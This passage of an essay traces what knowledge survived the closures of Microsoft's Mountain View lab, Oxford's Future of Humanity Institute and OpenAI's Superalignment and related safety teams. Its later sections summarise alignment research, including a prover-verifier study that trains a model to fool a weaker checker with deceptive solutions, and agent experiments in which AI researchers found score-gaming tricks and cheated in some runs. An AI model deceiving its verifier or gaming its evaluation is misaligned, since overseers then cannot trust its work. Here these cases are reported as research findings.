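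Aaronson reported in *Microsoft SVC* that theorists in the Bay Area and beyond were quickly organizing visiting positions for people from the laboratory until they found permanent work, and that MIT's theory group would probably take part. The offers showed goodwill and suggested that many institutions could host the researchers. But the positions were temporary and at separate universities, so they could keep individuals in research without keeping the group of about 15 theorists together. Posts written in the first weeks can't show where the researchers finally settled.

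Some of the laboratory's best-known ideas were already public when it closed. Cynthia Dwork was starting to think about differential privacy there around 2005. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data will barely change the result of an analysis. Another group had built Dryad, which spreads a large computation over many machines by describing it as a network of connected steps. Bailis, who worked on databases and distributed systems, called Dryad and its companion DryadLINQ "hugely influential" the day after Microsoft confirmed the closure. Other researchers could keep using the published ideas after the laboratory closed. The unfinished projects were at greater risk of being lost, and they are much harder to count because few outsiders knew about them.

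A columnist in Communications of the ACM compared Microsoft's closure of a research site with the decline of IBM Research, which he had left in 1995. IBM Research suffered a "mass exodus of talent" during the 1990s and, in his view, never fully recovered, although it still produced occasional outstanding work. He thought leadership in computing research had passed to Microsoft, which had close to 1,000 researchers. Another laboratory therefore gained some of what IBM lost. Microsoft's research organization was also about twenty times the size of the site it closed, so the company still had other groups that could take up some of the work.

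### How similar are AI safety groups?

Many AI safety groups are closer in size to the Mountain View laboratory than to Bell Labs. When a group of twenty closes, the survival of a particular method can depend on what one or two people do next, and the average effect across thousands of Bell patents is little help in predicting that.

Secrecy makes the comparison less favourable for teams inside AI companies. Bell had to describe an invention publicly to patent it, and the theorists at Microsoft had colleagues around the world who knew their work. A company safety team may leave behind internal reports and code that no outsider has seen. Free licences would help nobody until the company published the material. As with the Alto files, a company may eventually agree to do so, but it may take decades. A university institute whose members have published most of their ideas is in a better position,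 though its failed experiments may be no easier to find.

The number of possible employers also matters. Theorists who lost their jobs in 2014 could look to universities in many countries. AI safety researchers can look to universities, non-profits, government institutes and other AI companies, but their realistic options depend on their work. A researcher can write about the long-term risks of AI almost anywhere, but testing a company's safeguards before it releases a model requires a job at such a company or an agreement with one. The Bell study's telecommunications result is the most relevant here, because free access to the patents did not help inventors who had no way into the industry. Contracts may narrow the choice further.

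Expensive equipment causes a related problem. A theorist from Microsoft could resume work with little more than a desk and some colleagues, while researchers on a system like Dryad needed many machines. Interlisp-D outlived Xerox's specialized machines because the C version of its virtual machine could replace them. A researcher who loses access to an unreleased AI model has no such substitute. Her general methods may carry over to another model, but she will have to check which of her results still hold.

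## What survived the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute?

FHI depended much less on special equipment than a safety team inside an AI company does. Its researchers worked mainly on philosophy, forecasting, biosecurity and AI policy, and most of them could continue their work with a laptop and a library. They also knew months in advance that their contracts would end, whereas Microsoft's researchers in Mountain View had a day's notice. FHI's knowledge should therefore have been fairly easy to save, but much of it had left the institute before anyone knew it would close.

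### Four years of departures

Two histories cover the institute's last years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the official final report. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff and put questions to the university.

Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. In his report, Sandberg labels a floor plan from October 2019 as the point of maximum density. The institute was also well funded, with a £13.3 million grant in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Then Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring or raising funds.

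| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The faculty freezes hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | FHI's largest team, on AI governance, becomes an independent organization; FHI settles into new offices |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigns |
| June 2022 | Tanya Singh, a senior operations manager, leaves; staff numbers are back to their 2017 level |
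| 2022 | FHI loses the ability to update its website |
| January to August 2023 | The university suspends Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder and director |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| March 2024 | A university IT worker tells a researcher that FHI is closing |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze did so much damage because FHI employed people on short contracts, usually for two or three years. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg acknowledged that these contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". He estimates that the institute offered an extension to about 30% of those it hired. At that rate, if ten researchers had started three-year contracts just before the freeze, seven would have left by late 2023, even if nobody had resigned early. In normal years FHI would have hired newcomers who could learn from them before they left. Ough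 reports that the university occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but not enough to make up for the losses.

Operations staff who left took research knowledge with them too. According to Sandberg, most of the successful operations staff also joined research discussions and helped write papers. When Singh left after five years, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

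The university suspended Bostrom after an offensive email he had written in 1996 resurfaced. It forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated, so for about seven months they could not consult the person who had led the institute since 2005. The university later accepted that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. By then, FHI had been losing experienced staff for almost three years and had hired very few people.

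### Who was to blame?

On its memorial website, the Future of Humanity Institute attributes its decline to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. As an example, Sandberg says that FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. He also complains that the faculty made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, which was a serious obstacle for an institute that combined philosophy with computer science and biology.

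Some of the strongest criticism of FHI came from people who had worked there. Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, who thought that being uncooperative had repeatedly done the institute serious harm. Its staff travelled without completing risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill.

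In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom believed this set FHI back about a year in its dealings with administrators. Sandberg accepts part of the criticism. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made several serious mistakes in communicating with other departments, and did not adapt its informal structure well as it grew.

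The university's side is harder to assess because it has said little. Ough sent it detailed questions and received the short statement it had already issued, which recognized FHI's contribution and predicted that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would continue in the field. The faculty's chair declined to comment. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

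Bureaucracy alone is a weak explanation for FHI's closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, outlasted FHI under the same faculty. FHI's conduct probably mattered, though the faculty may also have found a conventional institute easier to tolerate. The dispute left FHI trying to preserve its work while the university controlled its premises, computers and web address.

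### Kept

Sandberg's final report is the most important thing FHI's members made to preserve what they knew. The 92-page report describes the institute's history and research topics, includes a section on its failures, and has 155 footnotes and many photographs.

The report is most valuable where it explains decisions that the published papers leave out. FHI studied the ethics of human enhancement for years and then mostly stopped, according to Sandberg because AI and threats to human survival had come to seem more urgent and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. He also explains that FHI handed its research on insurance models to another Oxford institute because the work, though useful, did not fit FHI's interests well. The archivists who published Xerox PARC's files often had to guess at the reasons for such decisions.

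Oxford's repository also holds the report *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), with a recorded deposit date of 12 April, four days before the closure. That copy is probably safer than the one on the memorial website, which will last only as long as somebody pays for the domain.

Many of Sandberg's footnotes point to copies of web pages in the Internet Archive. Four of these are pages from FHI's own site, all saved within the same minute on 7 April 2024. A person or an automatic program was evidently saving several pages together in the institute's last days. Other footnotes still point to the old site, including one for a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, so readers may have to look for archived copies of those pages.

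The memorial website lists seven books and a selection of papers, and links to archived versions of the old site. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page adds 26 technical reports, which FHI had issued itself because they were too short, technical or unusual for journals. It also includes 13 other papers from the old site that were "either unavailable elsewhere or very difficult to access".

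Those 13 papers give a rough idea of what readers would have lost if nobody had copied them. Several are about AI safety. Stuart Armstrong's 2013 paper covers the risks of "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. In a 2019 paper, Ryan Carey examined how useful quantilization would be against AI systems that exploit badly specified goals. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

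The archive page omits two reports that Sandberg cites, from 2014 and 2016, which FHI wrote with the reinsurance company Amlin. They may survive in Amlin's files or on a former researcher's computer, but an outsider would have to know whom to ask.

Other people have preserved part of the record. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* page lists recorded lectures by Bostrom, Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler. Ough also wrote a book chapter on FHI, *the misfit prodigy*, which Bostrom hosts on his own website. Ough's article is especially useful because he read the resignation letter, which Sandberg's report does not mention, and spoke to staff who disagreed with the director.

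### Lost or hard to reach

On the day FHI closed, a single page with a four-paragraph statement replaced its website at fhi.ox.ac.uk. An editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Future of Humanity Institute* later noted that there was "not much still there". Readers who follow an old link from a paper or policy document will therefore probably need the Internet Archive. They can find the page there if they have its exact address, but someone searching by subject may never find it.

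Web captures of the site are also a poor guide to FHI's last two years, because FHI could not update the site after 2022. Sandberg does not explain how FHI lost access.

The university also took back the computers. In March 2024, the IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, about the closure and asked for his machine. Neither Sandberg nor Ough describes what was on the returned computers, so it is unclear how much unpublished work they held or how much of it staff had copied. Sandberg kept his outside contacts by emailing his new address to thousands of people.

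After the staff left, the university barred the other occupants of Trajan House from using FHI's empty room. Little knowledge was probably lost as a result, because FHI had been in the building only since the pandemic and senior staff came in less often than they had before.

The greater physical loss had come earlier, when FHI moved out of Littlegate House and left its whiteboards behind. The boards covered about 200 degrees of the central room's walls, and Sandberg often learned what colleagues were working on by seeing it there. When he tried a calculation on a public board, other people would stop to check it or suggest changes, and some of those conversations became long collaborations. In his report, Sandberg notes beside a September 2021 photograph of the Trajan House lunch room that staff missed the old boards.

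Several boards survive as photographs in his report. One shows his 2008 estimates of how quickly a black hole could grow inside a planet. Another shows Drexler's diagram of possible technologies, with notes added by November 2013. A photograph preserves what was on a board at one moment, but not the conversation around it or which lines people later decided were wrong.

Even the picture captions depend on fading memories. Sandberg's caption for a picture of a meeting with the Global Priorities Institute lists the people at the table, but has three question marks in place of one name. He had been at FHI for 18 years by then, so few people were more likely to know the name.

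Ough describes two other boards whose contents would be hard to reconstruct. On one, Bostrom kept a running score for the institute, usually changing it at night, and never explained how he worked it out. On the other, a researcher sketched an idea that he briefly and mistakenly believed was a solution to AI safety. Ough does not describe the idea or what was wrong with it, so anyone who has the same idea may have to find the mistake again.

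### Unfinished

When FHI closed, some of its research still existed only in draft. Sandberg writes in the final report that his book *Grand Futures*, about the physical limits on what a very advanced civilization could achieve, contains most of FHI's results on the subject. An interviewer for the podcast Hear This Idea (2023) called the book "upcoming" a year before the closure, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, called it "hopefully forthcoming". Ough, writing after the closure, still expected it soon. Until it is published, anyone who wants to continue that work depends heavily on Sandberg's manuscript and his willingness to answer questions.

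Sandberg also posted a list of open questions separately from the final report. A successor could use such a list to decide where to start, but not to learn which approaches FHI had already tried. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he admitted that the institute often tried a problem without success, "marked a likely mining spot" and moved on. The final report covers the problems FHI marked in much more detail than how its attempts failed.

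A plan to expand one forecasting project never got far enough to leave any results. Jan Kulveit led the project during the first wave of COVID-19, when it advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers. Researchers can still study pandemic forecasting, but they can no longer gain the experience of doing it that year.

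FHI also failed to spend a large part of the £13.3 million grant. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and then the hiring freeze. He does not say how much was left or what happened to it. The unspent money shows that FHI did not close for lack of funds. It could have paid more researchers to learn from those who were leaving, but it wasn't allowed to hire them.

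### Where the people and programmes went

The AI governance team left in the best condition. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came to FHI in 2017 to set it up. In 2021 it became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and took its papers with it. Several of Sandberg's links to FHI's governance research lead to GovAI's website, including those for Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI capabilities. Readers could still find that work after FHI's site disappeared.

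Other FHI staff considered similar moves, including joining an Oxford college, transferring to the physics department, becoming independent, or having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom directed research. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff did not want to give up their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020, when he would have had many more colleagues to take with him and a large grant that funders might have agreed to move.

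GovAI's success suggests that a group preserves its knowledge better by leaving early and together than by waiting for its host to decide. The comparison is imperfect because GovAI began as FHI's largest team and worked on a subject of growing interest to governments. A group studying the fate of distant civilizations might have found independence harder.

A smaller project shows how one researcher can keep a method going. Katja Grace worked with Owain Evans and others at FHI on a survey that asked AI researchers when they expected machines to match human abilities. That work grew into AI Impacts, a separate project. Follow-up surveys ran in 2022 and 2023, and Grace was lead author of the 2023 paper. Anyone could reuse the published questions, but Grace also knew how the first survey had gone.

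Former members also took their skills into AI companies, government and other institutes. These were their positions when Ough wrote his history:

- Jan Leike, who later helped develop the training method behind most chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers, had led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to its competitor Anthropic.
- Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that was trying to build safer AI.
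- The philosopher Toby Ord was working on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford, at the Oxford Martin School.
- Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center, a new group that studies the long-term future. He hoped it would become something like FHI for northern Europe.

Ough also mentions alumni in think tanks and government agencies, and several junior researchers had already advised the British government on technology while they were at FHI. The institute therefore spread its ideas much more widely than a group of 40 could have from one office. But a list of successful alumni is little evidence of whether the knowledge they shared survived. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wrote a paper together on why humans have found no sign of alien civilizations. All three kept doing research after FHI closed and can still contact one another, but they no longer share an institute where one of them might happen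 to see the others' calculations.

### What the final report leaves out

Sandberg warns that the report is biased and incomplete. Other members contributed, but he wrote it from his own perspective and expected some of them would have emphasized different research. He was also a loyal member who had stayed for most of his career, whereas many junior researchers left after two or three years. The report gives much less space to their view of what FHI taught them or failed to teach them.

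The faculty's view is almost entirely absent from the published record. Its administrators presumably have their own records of the hiring freeze and the many disputes before it, and those records might support a different account of why FHI closed. Until someone publishes them, historians will depend mainly on people who regretted its closure.

The report also can't show an inexperienced researcher how FHI's members judged whether a strange question was worth a month's work. Sandberg lists what they valued, such as intellectual honesty and an interest in other disciplines, and one member he quotes doubts that anybody could recreate the institute by copying its structure. A newcomer at FHI could watch experienced colleagues choose a problem, argue over it and sometimes abandon it, but the report mostly covers problems on which they made progress.

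Interviews could still fill some of these gaps, because many of the people involved still work in related fields. But it is too late to answer some questions this way. For example, Peter Eckersley, a research associate who started another AI organization with Sandberg, died before Sandberg wrote the report.

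## Where did the Superalignment team's research go?

When OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, it kept the team's files and models and, at first, about 25 of its members. The research could therefore continue at OpenAI or wherever the departing members went. FHI's researchers, by contrast, had to find new employers when FHI closed.

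OpenAI founded the Superalignment team in July 2023 to learn within four years how to control AI systems "much smarter than us", according to its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had led the company's earlier alignment research. Leike said that most of the earlier alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), so some of the new team's knowledge came from before it was founded. The earlier group's approach was to train AI systems using human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually train them to do alignment research.

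The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned within days. The company then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, said that safety work would continue. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones.

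### The promised computing power

When OpenAI founded the team, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. Its computing power came through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra processors. Five of them said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing shares under their exit contracts. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

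Senator Brian Schatz's office asked OpenAI in a letter (2024) whether it would honour its 20% commitment. The company replied that it would do so over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

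Both accounts could be true, because Kahn's sources described what one team received and Altman described a total for all safety work. The founding announcement could mean that the computing power was for the team alone or for all safety work. OpenAI promised it to "this effort" in the same sentence that introduced the team, but also said that it expected many teams to contribute.

The size of the promise was also unclear. Computing power "secured to date" is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as a company buys more. If OpenAI's total had grown fivefold, the promised 20% would have been 4% of the new total. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation,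 puts the team's share at 1–2%. Only OpenAI's usage records could show conclusively how much the team and the rest of the company's safety research received.

The shortage limited what the team could leave behind, because researchers get no results or experience from experiments they can't run. One source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

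The team's best-documented experiment concerns a basic difficulty in controlling very capable AI. Companies train models partly on human judgments of their answers, but people may be unable to judge the answers of a model much smarter than they are. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

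1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then used it to label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on these flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score was the ceiling.

If the student merely copied its teacher, it would do no better than the small model. To measure how much better it did, they calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

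PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so PGR is 0.75. The measure becomes unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling model. With a gap of only two points, one extra point for the student would raise PGR by 0.5.

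The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Results differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% for the largest student with the weakest supervisor | A "confidence loss", which raised it to nearly 80% |
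| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations, without the human ratings |

The confidence loss addresses the risk that the student will learn its teacher's mistakes. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the simplest version, the student's loss has two parts:

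loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher's label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own best guess)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. When the student and teacher disagree, the second part rewards the student for keeping its own answer. This helps if the student already has a good grasp of the task, but can do harm if its guess is wrong.

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept because none worked on all three tasks. They also warned that the comparison with future AI might be too optimistic. Their large models had been trained on much human writing about similar tasks, whereas a superhuman model would need abilities that no human text demonstrates. A future model might also be much better at imitating human errors than their large models were at imitating a small model's errors.

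### What could outsiders rebuild?

OpenAI released code with the paper in December 2023 and announced a $10 million grants programme to encourage further research (OpenAI, *Weak-to-strong generalization*). In the code's instructions, also titled *Weak-to-strong generalization*, Ecoffet, Joglekar and colleagues described the code as "not well tested" and said its settings differed from the paper's. In their experience, it gave results similar to the paper's if the two models differed greatly in size and the user repeated the experiment several times.

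| Part of the experiment | Available to anyone | Available only at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The paper, including the PGR formula | |
| Code | A rewritten version for tasks with two possible answers | The original code and settings |
| Test questions | The language datasets and the chess puzzles | ChatGPT preference data |
| Models | GPT-2 and other open models | The GPT-4 family |

The public material was enough for people outside the team to start on this research. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, shows how to run the code and plot the results. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the language experiments using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in a model) and a student with 8 billion. It used 25 datasets and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. The student outperformed its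 supervisor on all of the other 21.

EleutherAI had less success with the confidence loss, which beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets but produced no statistically significant average improvement. This is compatible with the original finding, since Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit when the two models were close in size. EleutherAI's student had used 256 times as much training compute as its supervisor, under the group's rough assumption that compute rises with the square of a model's size, but OpenAI had tested far larger gaps. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 80% figure exactly without the company's models.

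Even so, the experiment was easier for outsiders to reproduce than the TEA laser that Collins studied, partly because PGR lets a newcomer quickly check whether a student model has learned more than its teacher. Outsiders mainly lacked large models, and a better explanation of the team's methods would not have provided them.

### The experiment moves to Anthropic

The experiment reappeared at Anthropic in 2026, with AI systems doing much of the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the task of raising PGR. Two of the five authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also co-written the 2023 paper, and Kirchner had helped write the code that OpenAI released.

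Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. The agents then proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time. This cost about $18,000.

This result does not show an improvement on the 80% from 2023, because the two experiments used different models and data. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, which made it easier to find tricks that raised the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, they found that the most common answer was often correct. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production-scale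 Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Leike and Kirchner could take their experience to Anthropic, but the new experiment needed no private material from OpenAI. It used open models from the Qwen family and public datasets. The original paper and code had also been public for more than two years, so newcomers could have begun the same project. Leike and Kirchner's work on both studies shows that former team members continued this research, but not that it required knowledge they had never written down.

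The Anthropic study also continued a second part of the team's plan. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* that the Superalignment team aimed to create "the first automated alignment researcher" with human-level abilities. Leike had listed AI that does alignment research among OpenAI's goals before the team existed, and he and Kirchner were now helping Anthropic, a competitor, build a limited version.

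*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 writing for the idea of automating alignment research. Kirchner co-wrote this report too, but Leike did not. AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas after an average of six hours, although only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs.

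The system also records much that a human team might lose. Before testing a method, each agent writes a short paper explaining how it works and why it might help. A monitoring model rejects the method if the paper leaves out an important detail or does not match the code. The agent then posts its result and code to a shared forum and keeps a file of what it has tried, so a successor could find the failed methods as well as the successful ones. But the humans who chose the ten problems and built the tests may know things that no agent wrote down.

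Anthropic's researchers released code for both projects. An outsider could study the instructions and repeat the tests, but would still need an AI model capable of running the agents.

### Papers after the breakup

Three more of the team's papers appeared in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded it. For one of them, collecting the data alone had taken several months. This delay between research and publication is one reason a publication list is a poor guide to whether a research group still exists.

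*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding recognizable concepts inside a language model. The model represents text as long lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a very large dictionary, ideally with one concept per entry. Gao and colleagues built one with 16 million entries for GPT-4. They kept only the strongest few entries at each step, which made the tool easier to tune.

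They also reduced a common fault in which entries stop responding to anything. Without their fixes, this could happen to up to 90% of entries, but it happened to only 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary. The autoencoder still missed a great deal. When they replaced some of GPT-4's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

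Gao and colleagues released their code, a full set of autoencoders for the small, open model GPT-2, and a website for viewing the patterns they had found in GPT-2 and GPT-4. Outsiders can therefore browse some of the team's GPT-4 findings and apply the method to a model they can run. They cannot use the method to examine how GPT-4 handles new text, because that requires GPT-4 itself.

A second paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), describes CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize other models' work. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle errors into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

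CriticGPT found more of the errors inserted into code than did experienced programmers who spent around 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It sometimes flagged errors that didn't exist, but less often when a person worked with it. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much initial training to match its rate of finding inserted errors.

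The critics in "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" belonged to the GPT-4 family, and almost all of their training examples came from OpenAI's own process for improving ChatGPT. The paper does not list a release of code or models among its contributions. Another company could still follow the method by hiring programmers to plant errors in its own models' code. It could also avoid some mistakes by reading the paper. McAleese and colleagues report, for instance, that training on critiques of unaltered code produced worse critics, partly because the raters agreed with one another less often.

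In the third paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's reasoning easier to check. They trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. In one it tried to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, and in the other it tried to fool the smaller model with wrong ones. Over repeated rounds, people working under time pressure became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at spotting the deceptive ones. The honest solutions were less accurate than those of a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax".

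The larger and smaller models both came from the GPT-4 family, but the mathematics problems were public, and the paper explains the training procedure and its theory in detail. A university group could try the method on open models, although it might get different results.

### Where the trail ends

Notes in the 2024 papers suggest who had left. Two papers have a note that Leike did the work while at OpenAI, and the prover-verifier paper has the same note for Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda. It has none for Kirchner, so he probably moved to Anthropic after it appeared. If so, OpenAI lost some of the team's knowledge after May 2024. Someone who accepted a new post inside the company could still leave months later.

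It is harder to tell who took over the work at OpenAI. The credits in the three papers list the interpretability, "scalable oversight" and "games" groups of a team that no longer existed, but no successor. Kahn does not say where the 25 remaining members went. Later papers by the same people could show that a method survived, but not whether OpenAI had made anyone responsible for it.

The work on critics had a slight visible influence at Anthropic, where Wen and colleagues included critic training among the four methods they tuned by hand. They treated it as one published technique among several, so its inclusion is weak evidence that anyone brought unpublished knowledge about CriticGPT from OpenAI.

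Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. He co-wrote the weak-to-strong and sparse autoencoder papers, but his move alone does not show that either line of research continued there. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no access to the team's work after November 2023, so he may have known little about its last six months.

The team's attempts to build an automated researcher at OpenAI are also difficult to trace. The four papers cover methods that might help such a system supervise or check other models, but none describes an automated researcher that the team built. Even less is known about the ambitious ideas that lacked computing power, because Kahn's source did not say what they were.

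## What is lost when a company breaks up a safety team but keeps its work?

After dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI disbanded two more safety teams and reorganized most of the others. Many of the people affected stayed, at least for a while, and the company kept their files.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Disbanded the AGI Readiness team | Economists to a new chief economist, the rest to several teams |
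| February 2026 | Disbanded the Mission Alignment team | Seven employees to other teams |
| July 2026 | Merged its safety and research organizations | Safety teams to a new vice-president of research and safety |
| Late July 2026 | Changed how it led preparedness work | Separate leaders for each type of risk; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

### A handover that didn't last

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When he resigned as senior adviser for AGI readiness in October 2024, he told colleagues where his team's work would go, in a message that The Obsolete Newsletter reprinted. His team's economists would join Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the others would join various teams. Brundage was also working with Joshua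 Achiam to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team that Achiam was building.

The handover before Brundage left was better than the one Microsoft's Mountain View researchers could arrange in a day, because some of the projects had a named recipient and Brundage offered to meet colleagues before leaving.

The new team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". In July 2026 Achiam told colleagues that he was leaving too, according to Maxwell Zeff of Wired. Within 21 months, the projects had lost the person who handed them over, the team that received them and that team's leader. Someone else at OpenAI may have continued them, but there would have been fewer people to ask why Brundage's team had set them up as it did.

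Brundage also wrote that he had told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. The company keeps such advice only if the people who heard it stay or someone wrote it down. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had announced a month earlier that she was leaving.

### How many people left?

The best-known count of departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. The article names ten who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and several others who had written the Superalignment team's papers.

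Kokotajlo knew the people involved and still had friends at the company, but he didn't publish a list. His estimate excludes people who worked only on the safety of current products, so someone who defined AGI safety more broadly might have counted a larger group and found a smaller share gone. The estimate also counts researchers who moved to other teams as remaining, whether or not they continued their old work. Kokotajlo said some of them could work on similar projects.

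The Obsolete Newsletter made a narrower count, covering four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage co-wrote. Only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI still worked there in October 2024. The 29 may include some people twice, and the newsletter acknowledged that five years is a long time at a startup. But this count is more useful to someone trying to continue a particular project, because it shows how few of the people who could explain it remain at the company.

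Former staff can also bring expertise back. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the safety committee of its foundation's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He probably knows why the early alignment team made many of its choices. But he had been away for five years, and board members oversee research rather than carry it out.

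### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team to assess whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon (OpenAI, 2023). The team changed leaders often. Its founder, Aleksander Mądry, moved to another research role in July 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 to work on healthcare. In December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic two months later.

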